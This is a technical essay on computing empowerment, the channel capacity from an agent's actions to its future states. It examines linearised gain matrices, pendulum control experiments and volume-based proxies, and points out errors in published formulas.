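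Neither the largest singular value nor the determinant depends on P, so each ranks A and B the same way at every power. The largest singular value is 3 for A and 2 for B, so it ranks A first, which is wrong when P is above 1.25. The determinant is 1.5 for A and 4 for B, so it ranks B first, which is wrong when P is below 1.25.

When the two proxies agree on a pair of states and there are only two singular values, their order is right at every power. To see this, let s have the larger g₁ and the larger product, and give s the power split that is best for t. The capacity is half the logarithm of

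(1 + g₁²P₁)(1 + g₂²P₂) = 1 + (P₁ − P₂)g₁² + P₂(g₁² + g₂²) + g₁²g₂²P₁P₂.

Water-filling never gives the weaker channel more power, so P₁ − P₂ is nonnegative. A state with the larger g₁ and the larger product also has the larger sum g₁² + g₂². Each term is therefore at least as large for s as for t. Someone who doesn't know the right P can compute both proxies and trust the comparisons where they agree.

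### Weak actions in a nonlinear system

The low-power limit does not require linear dynamics. *Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation* (Kostal, 2010) shows that, for a general smooth channel, the mutual information approaches tr(JΣ)/(2 ln 2) bits as an input distribution of fixed shape shrinks towards zero. Σ is the covariance of the input, and J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the outcome probabilities respond to small changes in the input. If the noise has variance 1 and does not depend on the actions, J = GᵀG. Under a power constraint P, the best Σ puts all the power into the strongest direction, which again gives g₁²P/(2 ln 2) bits.

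A limit on the average squared action permits a source that almost always does nothing and occasionally takes a very large action, but fixing the shape of the action distribution excludes it. If large actions have disproportionately large effects, such a source can transmit more than the linear formula gives, however small P is.

A hard limit on each action rules this out, but it also changes the quantity to compare. If every action must stay between −Δ and Δ, Kostal's formula gives at most Δ²/2 times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J. When the signs of the entries allow it, the source reaches this bound by pushing all the actions to their limits together. Two states could therefore rank differently under a power constraint and under hard limits, even for a very weak agent. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under hard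 limits.

### A missing square

The 2012 paper by Salge and colleagues writes each term of the sum as ½ log(1 + σᵢPᵢ) and defines σᵢ as the singular values of the gain matrix, so it has gᵢPᵢ where it should have gᵢ²Pᵢ. In Telatar's derivation, the symbol in that position stands for the square of a singular value, which may explain the error. The unsquared version recurs in the 2013 survey, in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020), and in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023). Chung and colleagues use a form equivalent to the squared version, half the logarithm of the determinant of the outcome's covariance. The gain matrix appears twice in that covariance, which squares its singular values.

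The unsquared formula cannot be right, because it makes the computed empowerment depend on the choice of units. Measuring accelerations in cm/s² instead of m/s² multiplies the numerical value of every action by 100, divides every gain by 100, and multiplies the power by 10,000. This leaves gᵢ²Pᵢ unchanged but makes gᵢPᵢ 100 times as large.

In the two-state example, the unsquared formula gives ½ log₂(1 + 3P) for A and log₂(1 + P) for B. These are equal at P = 1, while the true capacities are equal at P = 1.25, so the formula puts the states in the wrong order between those values. At P = 1.1, the true capacities are 1.72 bits for A and 1.68 for B, but the unsquared formula gives 1.05 and 1.07. A's true capacity exceeds B's by less than 0.08 bits throughout this range. In a real system, the formula can shift the value of P at which two states tie by much more.

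### The pendulum's gain matrix

Salge and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum whose motor applies an acceleration u. Let φ be the angle from the upright position, φ̇ the angular speed, and ω² the gravitational acceleration divided by the pendulum's length. In each time step of length Δt, they add φ̇Δt to the angle and (ω² sin φ + u)Δt to the speed. After three steps with accelerations u₀, u₁ and u₂, the gain matrix is:

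| | u₀ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final angle | 2Δt² | Δt² | 0 |
| Final speed | cΔt | Δt | Δt |

where

c = 1 + ω²Δt² cos Φ and Φ = φ + 2φ̇Δt + ω²Δt² sin φ.

Φ is the angle the pendulum would reach in two steps without any action. The first push changes the speed, the speed changes the angle, and the new angle changes the pull of gravity, which affects the speed again. This takes three steps, so with only one or two, the matrix and the empowerment are the same in every state.

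At any horizon, a fully linear system has the same empowerment in every state, because its gain matrix does not depend on the state. If the noise and the power limit are constant, linearised empowerment differs between states only because the dynamics are nonlinear, which makes the best linear approximation vary with the state. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) gives the full solution for linear systems in continuous time.

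Salge and colleagues derive every entry with a common factor Δt but omit it from the matrix they use. With the correct capacity formula, this is equivalent to replacing P with P/Δt². The omission only rescales P at a fixed time step, but it distorts comparisons between time steps, because the effective power is 100 times the stated value at Δt = 0.1 and less than half of it at Δt = 1.5. Zhao and colleagues use the same three-step matrix, also without the factor, as the ground truth for judging methods that use neural networks to fit the gain matrix or a bound. Their reference landscape is therefore a proxy, and because their own method also uses the unsquared formula, comparing the two cannot expose that error.

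### Why the landscape inverts

The state enters the three-step matrix only through c, so the ordering of states can be worked out by hand. Before the division by the noise, the singular values satisfy

g₁² + g₂² = Δt²(5Δt² + c² + 2) and g₁²g₂² = Δt⁶[(c − 2)² + 5].

If ω²Δt² is at most 1, c lies between 0 and 2. As c increases over this range, the sum rises and the product falls, so the larger singular value rises. The largest singular value and the determinant therefore rank any two states with different c in opposite orders, and the order of every such pair reverses at some power. At low power the best states are those with cos Φ = 1, from which the pendulum would coast to the upright angle in two steps. These states form a ridge that leads to the upright rest position. At high power the states on this ridge are the worst, and the hanging rest position is among the best.

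For example, let ω² = 10 per second squared, which is a pendulum about a metre long, and let Δt = 0.3 seconds. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both the angle, in radians, and the speed, in radians per second. The matrix, in units of the noise, then has these singular values:

| Rest position | c | g₁ | g₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1.9 | 7.34 | 0.82 | 6.04 |
| Hanging | 0.1 | 4.34 | 1.83 | 7.92 |

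Near the top, gravity amplifies the first push, so all three actions mainly change the final speed. Near the bottom, gravity nearly cancels the first push's effect on the speed but leaves its effect on the angle, so the agent can control the two more independently, though less strongly. At P = 1, empowerment is 2.89 bits in the upright position and 2.42 bits in the hanging one. At P = 10, the hanging position has more, with 5.36 bits against 5.12. The order changes at P = 3.3. At that power, a typical first push moves the pendulum by no more than about 8 degrees in two steps, so error in the linear approximation does not explain the reversal.

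The upright position would still have higher empowerment at low power if we replaced the power constraint with a small hard limit on each action, because all entries of J are positive here and their sum grows with c.

The unsquared formula gives a crossing at P = 3.2, which is close to the true value only because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true crossing scales with the noise variance, so at a standard deviation of 1 it moves to P = 332, while the unsquared formula gives P = 32. Salge and colleagues set the noise variance to 1 in their examples, so their landscapes may invert at the wrong power if their program used the formula as printed.

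### The pendulum experiments

Salge and colleagues computed their landscapes from a four-step version of the matrix. In their control experiment, the pendulum started at rest, hanging down. Every hundredth of a second, the controller compared several evenly spaced accelerations between −√Pᵢ and √Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the power available for one step. Like Jung and colleagues' controller, it chose the one that led to the state with the highest empowerment, but it looked half a second ahead and applied its choice for only a hundredth of a second.

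The controller cannot apply accelerations larger than √Pᵢ, but the capacity formula uses a Gaussian source with variance Pᵢ, which exceeds that size about 32% of the time. The computed empowerment therefore includes accelerations that the controller could never apply.

In a typical successful run, the motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it again swung the pendulum back and forth at full strength until it neared the top. The motor then braked the pendulum on the way up, and it came to rest upright. Empowerment on the landscape shown with this run ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits. These values are low partly because the noise is large. Its variance of 1 in the angle means a standard deviation of one radian, or 57 degrees.

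The researchers then varied P and Δt, each between 0.1 and 1.5. The pendulum either swung up and rested at the top, kept oscillating, or stayed down. P limits the real motor, but Δt affects only the empowerment calculation. At every P they tried, at least one Δt brought the pendulum to rest at the top, so the failures at the same P came from the empowerment landscape and not from the pendulum's mechanics.

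Very short time steps failed because the calculation did not extend far enough into the future. As Δt shrinks, Φ approaches the current angle, so empowerment no longer depends on the speed and the ridges leading to the top disappear. In the worst case, the controller pushed the pendulum straight towards the top until gravity balanced the motor, where it stuck. In other runs, the pendulum reached the top too fast and kept rotating. Very long steps made the stepwise approximation poor. At Δt = 1.5, the landscape contained fine ripples and control got worse.

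High power could also keep the pendulum down. The researchers plotted landscapes for powers P of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At Δt = 0.7, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position as P increased, and the controller then gained nothing by leaving it. They attributed the ridge to water-filling bringing in the second channel, as in the two-state example.

They also noticed that the inversion roughly coincided with the power at which the pendulum could reach any position without swinging back and forth, and suspected that it reflects a real change in the system. The 2013 survey suggests that an agent with strong actuators can stay at the bottom because it can get anywhere from there. But the two powers cannot coincide in general, because whether a motor can lift the pendulum depends on gravity and not on the sensor, whereas the power at which two states swap rank by empowerment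 is proportional to the noise variance. In the three-step example with a noise standard deviation of 1, the swap occurs at a typical acceleration of 10.5 radians per second squared per step, close to gravity's maximum of 10. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it occurs at only 1.05.

### Estimating the matrix from samples

When the equations of motion are unknown, one can estimate the gain matrix by trying action sequences and fitting a linear function to the outcomes. Salge and colleagues did this for Δt = 0.7 and P = 0.1 with two sets of 625 sequences. The regular set contained every combination of five acceleration levels over four steps (5⁴ = 625). They drew the random set uniformly from the same range of accelerations.

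The regular samples gave an empowerment landscape close to the one from the equations. The random samples gave a noisy landscape that still showed low empowerment around the hanging position. A pendulum that followed the noisy landscape usually left the bottom but in most cases failed to stabilise at the top.

Part of the difference may come from how they fitted the matrix. They estimated it by least squares as

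Ĝ = (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀY,

where each row of F contains the four actions of one sample and the same row of Y contains the resulting angle and speed. This formula has no constant term for K(s), the state the pendulum reaches without any action. In the regular design every action averages exactly zero, so K(s) cancels. In a random sample the averages are slightly off, and the fit attributes part of K(s) to the actions. With 625 accelerations drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, a K(s) of one radian shifts a coefficient by about 0.23. That is a large error, since the true effect of the third action on the angle is Δt² = 0.49. Adding a column of ones to F, or subtracting the outcome of doing nothing, would remove it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against random sampling as such.

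### Comparison with the sampled landscapes

The landscapes that took days to compute with the sampled methods took less than a second with the linear method when the matrix was known. This was fast enough to compute empowerment while the pendulum was moving.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Salge and colleagues plotted three landscapes from Jung and colleagues' sampled method beside three from the linear method and found that most peaks and troughs coincided. For a pendulum with low power, all the methods they examined assigned low empowerment to the hanging position and high empowerment to the upright position and a path towards the top. Greedy controllers based on the sampled and linear landscapes also moved the pendulum along similar trajectories.

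The settings of the two sets of landscapes differed considerably:

| | Sampled landscapes | Linear landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | fixed range for each action | average squared size |
| Power P | none | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Length of a step | 0.2 s | 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 s |
| Number of steps | 1, 2 and 3 | at least 3 for a landscape that is not flat |

The sampled landscapes thus used horizons of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and the linear ones used horizons of at least 1.5 to 3.9 seconds. The sampled landscape for a single step also had clear structure, whereas the linear method would give the same value everywhere at that horizon. Salge and colleagues acknowledged that the parameters do not correspond exactly and called the comparison qualitative. Being able to vary both P and Δt also makes it easier to find a linear landscape that resembles a given sampled one.

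The comparison is visual and covers only one system, which has two state coordinates. It doesn't include a typical error in bits or the share of state pairs that both methods rank in the same order. The matching peaks and troughs make it plausible that the linear method can find good target states for a weak pendulum, but they are little evidence of how well it ranks the states in between. Even a closer match would not prove either method right, because the sampled values are also approximations.

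Salge and colleagues found that most disagreements and control failures arose when P or Δt was large. They attributed this both to the linear approximation getting worse and to the true empowerment changing with the agent's strength and horizon. Only the first is an error of the method. Separating the two effects requires computing a reference value from the nonlinear dynamics with the same power constraint, noise and horizon.

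## Long horizons, large actions and contact

One can write out the pendulum's gain matrix by hand for three steps, and a computer can build it for hundreds of steps by multiplying small matrices along the passive path, which the system follows if the agent does nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues used this method to compute empowerment over half a second in one-millisecond steps. The method takes little compute even at long horizons, but it describes only the effects of small actions near the passive path.

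### The sensitivity matrix

At step k of the passive path, let the Jacobian Jₖ hold the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, and let bₖ hold the derivatives of the next state with respect to the action. A small action at step 0 changes state 1 in proportion to b₀. The dynamics then carry this change forward, so state 2 changes by J₁b₀ and state 3 by J₂J₁b₀. The sensitivity matrix collects all these effects:

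| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | b₀ | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | J₁b₀ | b₁ | 0 |
| State 3 | J₂J₁b₀ | J₂b₁ | b₂ |

The bottom row is the gain matrix G(s), and water-filling over its singular values gives the capacity. The method is linear only in the actions, because the passive path follows the full nonlinear equations. For a pendulum and 500 steps, G has 2 rows and 500 columns. The computation grows in proportion to the horizon, while in the sampled method it grows exponentially.

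Tiomkin and colleagues define generalised empowerment as the capacity from any block of actions to any block of later states. The sensitivity of states to actions can be arranged in a matrix with a column for each action and a row for each later state. The bottom row gives ordinary empowerment, and the first column gives the capacity from a single initial push to the whole path that follows. They relate this second case to causal entropic forcing, a proposal that agents maximise the entropy of their future paths, but the capacity counts only the variety caused by the push. The bottom left entry describes how one early push affects one much later state.

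That last case leads to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths separate. If gᵢ(n) is the i-th singular value of the bottom left entry after n steps, the corresponding exponent is

λᵢ = lim (1/n) ln gᵢ(n) as n → ∞.

If the agent can push the state in every direction, these are the system's ordinary Lyapunov exponents. Otherwise they cover only the directions that the agent's push can reach, and Tiomkin and colleagues call them control Lyapunov exponents. (Their printed formula gives twice these values, which does not affect the order of states.)

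With fixed observation noise, each positive exponent eventually adds λᵢ/ln 2 bits of linearised capacity per step. An upright pendulum one metre long has an exponent of 3.13 per second, so its linearised capacity grows by about 4.5 bits per second. The true capacity cannot keep growing this way. Under the linear equations, an initial offset of 0.001 radians grows to 6 radians in three seconds, which is nearly a full turn. If the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the angle can carry at most about 3.9 bits, however long the horizon.

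In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) drop the channel and use the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents as the agent's objective. They object that mutual information requires a designer to choose which variables count as input and output. Their quantity avoids this choice, but it does not depend on the power limit, the noise or the gains bₖ. If an unstable machine's motor stopped working, its empowerment would fall to zero while the sum of its positive exponents stayed the same.

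### Pendulums and the time step

Tiomkin and colleagues tested three versions of generalised empowerment on a 1 kg, 1 m pendulum. The motor could apply at most 1 Nm, about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. With a horizon of 0.5 seconds, a greedy controller swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright. This took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 seconds with each of the other two versions. The controller then needed only very small torques to keep the pendulum upright.

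The linear approximation is accurate near both rest positions in this experiment. A constant torque of 1 Nm for half a second moves the pendulum by about 0.10 radians from the bottom and 0.15 from the top, and the sine of such a small angle is almost equal to the angle.

The same method raised a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its links. This was not certain to work, because the controller cannot move the state in every direction. The method also raised a pole on a cart by applying force only to the cart. These results show that the method can control both systems, but the researchers did not compare the computed values with a reference capacity from the nonlinear equations.

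The paper tests the effect of the time step by halving it repeatedly for a pendulum at rest at the top, at rest at the bottom, and passing the bottom at 5 radians per second. The computed empowerment converged in all three cases. In theory, convergence requires a limit on the energy of the actions, Σaₖ²Δt, rather than on Σaₖ². With an energy limit and squared singular values, the capacity approaches that of the continuous-time system. The paper's formula doesn't square the singular values, so its results would shrink to zero if Σaₖ² were fixed and grow without bound if the energy were fixed. The program therefore probably scaled its quantities differently.

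Convergence matters because a coarse time step can reverse the ranking of states by empowerment. With three steps of 0.3 seconds, the hanging pendulum had higher empowerment than the upright one at high power. The stepping rule causes this reversal because it multiplies areas in the plane of angle and speed by 1 − ω²Δt² cos φ at each step, whereas a real frictionless pendulum preserves them. With ω² = 10 and Δt = 0.3, the factor is 0.1 at the top and 1.9 at the bottom. The ranking at high power is determined by the product of the singular values, which measures such an area.

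The following table compares the stepping rule with an exact solution of the linearised equations of motion, using the same noise and holding each of the three accelerations constant for 0.3 seconds:

| Rest position | Product, stepping rule | Product, exact | Capacity at P = 10, stepping rule | Capacity at P = 10, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6.04 | 11.07 | 5.12 bits | 6.17 bits |
| Hanging | 7.92 | 3.93 | 5.36 bits | 4.41 bits |

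In continuous time, the upright position has the higher linearised capacity at every power and horizon. With x = ωT, where T is the horizon, the squared product of the singular values is proportional to sinh²x − x² at the top and to x² − sin²x at the bottom. The value at the top is always larger, because sinh²x + sin²x exceeds 2x² for every positive x. The largest singular value is also larger at the top, and together these two inequalities make the capacity larger there at any power. Salge and colleagues used the same stepping rule with even longer steps, so the ridge of high empowerment they found around the hanging position may have the same cause.

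### Noise that passes through the dynamics

Observation noise affects only the reading of the final state. Process noise, such as gusts of wind or an unsteady motor, disturbs the system along the way, and the dynamics amplify or damp it just as they do the actions. The final deviation from the passive path is therefore

Ga + Hη + z,

where a is the action sequence, η the process noise and z the observation noise. The matrix H consists of the same products of Jacobians as G, but starts from the places where the noise enters.

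Suppose that the process noise enters exactly where the actions do, with variance q at each step, and that the observation noise has variance 1. The noise in channel i then has variance 1 + qgᵢ², so water-filling has to use

gᵢ² / (1 + qgᵢ²)

in place of gᵢ². When gᵢ is large, this approaches 1/q, and a further increase in the gain no longer helps, because it amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

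Without observation noise, the gains cancel completely. Every state with k channels then has the same capacity, (k/2) log₂(1 + P/(kq)), and the empowerment landscape is flat. This would happen with Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum, because the random torque enters their equations the same way as the motor's torque. The pendulum's landscape varies only because they also add observation noise to the final state.

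Process noise also limits how much a longer horizon can add to capacity. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* shows that, with a perfect sensor, the capacity of a linear system stays finite as the horizon grows, even if every deviation from the passive path grows exponentially. With only observation noise, the same unstable system's capacity would grow without limit.

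Treating process noise as observation noise can rank states by empowerment in the wrong order. With observation noise alone and P = 1, state A from the water-filling example (singular values 3 and 0.5) has slightly more empowerment than state B (2 and 2). Adding process noise with q = 0.1 lowers their capacities to 1.26 and 1.28 bits, which reverses the order. If the process noise enters elsewhere, for example as a side wind on a vehicle whose motor only pushes forwards, its effect depends on how the dynamics mix the forward and sideways directions.

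### How large an action can be

The linear method ignores the curvature of the response. Let u be a direction in the space of action sequences, with length 1, and let r be the size of the action in that direction. The final state then moves by

rGu + ½r²Q(u) + …,

where Q(u) is the second derivative of the final state in the direction u. The two terms have the same size when

r* = 2|Gu| / |Q(u)|.

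For an action a tenth the size of r*, the second-order term is a tenth of the linear one. The formula for capacity assumes a Gaussian source, whose typical action in channel i has size √Pᵢ, so √Pᵢ should be well below r* in every channel that receives power. A channel with a small gain tends to violate this condition first. If the gain is zero, the linear method assigns the channel no capacity, even if larger actions have an effect. For example, slightly bending the elbow of a fully stretched arm leaves its reach unchanged to first order, but bending it further shortens the reach considerably.

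A long horizon makes r* smaller in an unstable system. Consider a state x that obeys dx/dt = λx + βx², with λ and β positive, and an agent that pushes it from 0 to a. The exact solution gives

x(T) ≈ a e^(λT) + (β/λ) a² e^(λT)(e^(λT) − 1),

up to terms in a³. The second term equals the first when a = λ / [β(e^(λT) − 1)], a size that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. Reducing the power makes the linear method accurate again, but the result is then the empowerment of a weaker agent.

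### Walls, gaps and collisions

With contact, the derivative at zero action can carry almost no information about what the agent can reach. Suppose a robot moves along a line by the distance it chooses, with P = 1 m², so that a typical action is about a metre. The observation noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. In the first situation, the robot is on open floor. In the second, it is in a slot with a wall 20 cm away on either side. In the third, it senses only the position of a box 10 cm in front of it, which it can push but not pull.

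| Situation | Gain at zero action | Linearised capacity | True capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Slot between walls | 1 | 6.64 bits | about 3.3 bits |
| Box 10 cm away | 0 | 0 bits | more than 5.2 bits |

Small actions do not reach the walls, so the linear method cannot distinguish the slot from open floor. If the floor in the slot were slightly smoother, so that each action moved the robot 10% further until it hit a wall, the linear method would rank the slot first, at 6.78 bits. The method underestimates empowerment near the box, because small actions do not touch the box and the gain is therefore zero, although larger actions can push the box to many distinguishable positions.

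Contact along the passive path causes a further problem at long horizons. If a drone's zero action means no thrust, it falls 1.2 metres in half a second. If it starts lower than that and lands without bouncing, a small change in thrust before the impact doesn't change its final height. The linear method therefore assigns it no control over its height, even if its rotors could easily keep it in the air. Defining zero action as hover thrust would solve this, but a moving drone could still drift into a wall.

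In *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region*, Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulties in planning for robot hands. The derivatives jump when a contact begins or ends, and they can be zero when nothing is touching. A hand can push an object but not pull it, whereas a linear model with a limit on the size of the actions treats both directions alike. They kept the linear model but required that bodies not overlap and that contact forces stay within friction limits. Similar constraints could improve estimates of empowerment, but the reachable set would no longer be an ellipsoid, and water-filling would not give the channel capacity.

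Another remedy is to smooth the contact, so that bodies exert a small force on each other before they touch. In the box example, this would give small actions an effect and raise the linearised capacity above zero. However, the result then depends on the amount of smoothing, and the computed capacity is for a modified system in which robots can move objects without touching them.

Chung and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a simulated hopping robot that they dropped to the ground. Standard linearised empowerment fluctuated strongly and fell to a low value, and its controller did not get the robot up. Their method, which linearises around a planned action sequence instead of zero action, brought the robot into a stable crouch. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the error in the capacity, because the two controllers also choose actions differently. Even with their method, a longer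 horizon did not consistently improve performance.

### Fitting the response over the real range

Instead of taking the derivative at zero, one can try actions of realistic size and fit a straight line to the outcomes. Reinhardt, Tjalma and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Rate*, compared these two approaches with an exact sampling method. They simulated a fluctuating input that drives an output through an S-shaped curve, and measured how much information the output's history carries about the input's history per unit of time. Making the curve steeper increased both the gain and the nonlinearity.

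Both approximations were accurate at low gain. At high gain, linearising the equations always overestimated the rate, because it missed the flattening of the curve at both ends. Using the correlations measured in simulations always underestimated the rate, but it was closer to the exact value at every setting tested. Both approximations' relative error depended mainly on the gain and much less on how fast the output responded.

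These rates are for a fixed input distribution, so they are not capacities. Linearisation does not always overestimate, since it gives zero for the box that the robot can push. The underestimate follows from a theorem that, for Gaussian input, the information computed from the measured covariances is at most the true mutual information, and therefore at most the capacity under the same power constraint.

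Empowerment researchers could use this bound directly. In the slot, a Gaussian source with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives 0.87 bits, because most actions end at a wall. A standard deviation of 8 cm gives 2.90 bits, close to the true value of about 3.3. For the box, a standard deviation of 1 metre gives 0.87 bits instead of zero. Researchers therefore have to optimise the width of the source separately for each state, and even then the remaining gap differs between states.

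Reinhardt and colleagues also found that nearly Gaussian statistics do not guarantee an accurate result. In a linear chemical system with discrete molecules, the Gaussian formula gave too low a value even when there were many molecules. The exact history distinguishes production events from decay events, but the Gaussian model merges them into one noise term. This matters less for a robot with continuous sensors than for an agent that senses individual events.

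### Choosing what the agent senses

An agent rarely senses its whole state. In the linear method, a sensor matrix M selects or combines the coordinates that count, and MG takes the place of G. Suppose that one state has gains of 3 and 0.5 on two separate coordinates, and another has gains of 2 on both. At P = 1, the sensor alone can decide which state has more empowerment:

| Sensor | Gains 3 and 0.5 | Gains 2 and 2 |
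|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 1.66 bits | 1.58 bits |
| First only | 1.66 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Second only | 0.16 bits | 1.16 bits |

If a sensor reports a single number, there is only one channel. With observation noise alone, that channel's capacity always rises with its gain, so states rank in the same order at every power. Whether the sensor reports one number or two therefore matters for Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum, because the paper describes the sensed output as the final angle but gives the state used in the calculation as angle and speed.

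*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) applies sensor matrices to groups. For each agent, the other agents' actions count as noise that, like process noise, passes through the dynamics before reaching the agent's sensor. This noise therefore depends on the other agents' source distributions, so the algorithm updates each agent's distribution in turn by water-filling until no agent can gain by changing its own.

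In one experiment, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums, and each agent sensed only its own angle. When one agent's motor was much stronger, that agent tended to reach the top and hold the other down. Agents of similar strength could both reach the top, but usually with less empowerment than a dominant agent had.

In another experiment, 125 agents moved at constant speed in a flock whose built-in dynamics turned each agent towards the heading of its neighbours. Each agent sensed only its own heading. Under these dynamics alone, the flock aligned and average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

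Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which agents stayed together and aligned when they maximised the number of different views they could reach through a simple artificial retina. This suggests that the sensor matters, but the two studies also differ in objectives, available actions and methods of calculation. A cleaner test would change only the sensor matrix in the same flock, keeping the horizon, power and noise fixed.

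## Counting outcomes by volume, entropy or variance

The linear method could not account for the walls of the slot, but a cruder calculation can. The robot can reach a stretch 40 cm long, and the observation noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If each distinguishable position takes up about 4.13 cm, the robot can reach 9.7 of them, or 3.3 bits, which is close to the true capacity. Proxies of this kind measure how widely the outcomes spread, by volume, entropy or variance. They need only a simulator and handle obstacles well, but they leave out the noise and rank states correctly only when the noise meets certain conditions.

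### The small-noise limit

Suppose the final state is X + Z. X is the outcome the actions would produce without noise, and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The mutual information is then

I(A;S′) = h(X + Z) − h(Z), where h(Z) = (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²).

If the noise is small compared with the reachable set, adding it hardly changes the distribution of outcomes, so h(X + Z) ≈ h(X). As in the discrete case, a uniform distribution over the reachable set has the highest entropy, which is log₂ V for a set of volume V. This gives

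C ≈ log₂ V − (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²).

The dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the actions can move the outcome, and V is a length, area or volume depending on d. Since √(2πe) is about 4.13, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of cells of side 4.13σ that fill the set.

The approximation never exceeds the capacity. The entropy power inequality, which limits from below the entropy of a sum of independent quantities, gives the slightly higher bound

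C ≥ (d/2) log₂(1 + V^(2/d) / (2πeσ²)).

Merhav and Shamai (2025), in *Volume-Based Lower Bounds to the Capacity of the Gaussian Channel*, extend this older result to many kinds of limits on the input. Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity of Amplitude-Constrained MIMO Channels*, pair it with an upper bound. For a box with sides L₁, …, L_d, it is

C ≤ Σ log₂(1 + Lᵢ / (4.13σ)).

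The small-noise formula is therefore at most 0.06 bits per dimension too low if every side is at least 100σ long. Favano, Ferrari and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Sphere Packing Bound for Vector Gaussian Fading Channels* that upper and lower bounds meet for every convex set as the noise vanishes.

When two states have the same d and the same noise, the second term of the formula cancels, and volume orders the states correctly once the noise is small enough. How small the noise must be depends on the shapes. The 8 by 0.1 strip and the unit square from the first section have areas of 0.8 and 1, so area always ranks the square first. The bounds confirm this order at σ = 0.001, but at σ = 0.1 the strip has at least 4.3 bits of empowerment and the square has at most 3.6, so area ranks them incorrectly.

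The proof by Favano and colleagues helps to explain the reversal. They enlarge the reachable set by a margin δ that grows with the noise, and count how many balls of noise fit into the enlarged set. In the plane, its area is

V + δ × perimeter + πδ².

The strip's perimeter is 16.2 and the square's is 4, so the strip's enlarged area exceeds the square's once δ is above 0.016. As the noise grows, the perimeter matters more relative to the original area.

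The uniform distribution also stops being the best source. On an interval, the best source uses finitely many points, and Dytso and colleagues cite a result that two points suffice when the interval is shorter than about 3.3σ. Abbott and Machta (2017) found in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* that the number of points grows as the 4/3 power of the interval's length in units of σ. The points therefore crowd together as the noise shrinks, and the source approaches the uniform one.

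### Sets of different dimension

Halving the noise adds d bits to the capacity in the small-noise limit. A set of higher dimension therefore always wins eventually, however small it is. Compare a train that can stop anywhere on 10 metres of straight track with a fingertip that can touch any point of a patch 0.1 by 0.1 metres:

| Noise σ, metres | Segment of length 10 | Patch of 0.1 by 0.1 | Higher |
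|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.24 bits | 9.19 bits | segment |
| 0.000242 | 13.29 bits | 13.29 bits | equal |
| 0.0001 | 14.56 bits | 15.84 bits | patch |

The crossing occurs where 10/(4.13σ) = 0.01/(4.13σ)², which gives σ = 0.01/(10 × 4.13), or about 0.00024. The upper and lower bounds place the exact crossing between 0.000242 and 0.000247, so the reversal is not an artefact of the approximation.

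No single measure of size reproduces this ranking. The segment has zero area, so log-area ranks the patch first at every noise level. If we instead compare the segment's length of 10 with the patch's area of 0.01, the segment always ranks first, whatever the noise level.

Few reachable sets are exactly flat, but many are thin, and log-volume exaggerates differences in their thickness. Abbott and Machta describe the same problem in statistics, where directions too thin to measure multiply a volume by a factor that might range from 10⁻³ in one place to 10⁻³⁰ in another, which changes the log-volume by 90 bits. If these factors are thicknesses in units of σ, such a direction adds less than 0.001 bits to the capacity in either place. One could leave out all directions thinner than the noise, but that requires knowing the noise.

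### Reachable volume as a safety reward

Daubt and Redder define the empowerment of a deterministic agent as the log-volume of the states it can reach without a collision. In support, they argue in an appendix that the small Gaussian noise they add to make the capacity finite does not affect which state has the highest empowerment. Their formula for the capacity subtracts the entropy of the noise from the largest entropy of the *noiseless* outcome, but the exact formula uses the entropy of the noisy outcome, which depends on σ. The segment and the patch are counterexamples to this claim, and so are the strip and the square, which have the same dimension as each other.

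The appendix treats a single real-valued outcome. In that case the claim is true if every reachable set is one interval, because the longer interval has the higher capacity at any noise level. The claim fails again when an obstacle splits a set in two. At σ = 1, two intervals of length 0.4 that lie 100 apart have a capacity of about 1 bit, whereas one interval of length 1 has at most 0.31 bits. It is still true that, for a given pair of states with equal dimension and different volumes, the order no longer changes once the noise is small enough.

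The algorithm simulates 150 random control sequences over one second and records where each ends. It takes the convex hull of the reachable end positions and subtracts the hulls of clusters of end positions whose trajectories collided. The remaining volume λ enters the reward

r = r_d log(cλ),

where r_d rises towards 1 as the agent nears its target and c is a safety coefficient. The logarithm is positive only if λ exceeds 1/c (the paper gives the condition as λ > c), so a smaller c demands more free space.

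This estimate can be too large because a convex hull fills in hollows. If a vehicle's end positions lie along a semicircular arc with a radius of 1 metre, for example, their true area is zero but the hull's is 1.57 square metres. The estimate can also be too small, because the subtraction can remove positions that the agent could have reached safely by another route. Both errors depend on the surroundings, so they don't cancel when one compares states.

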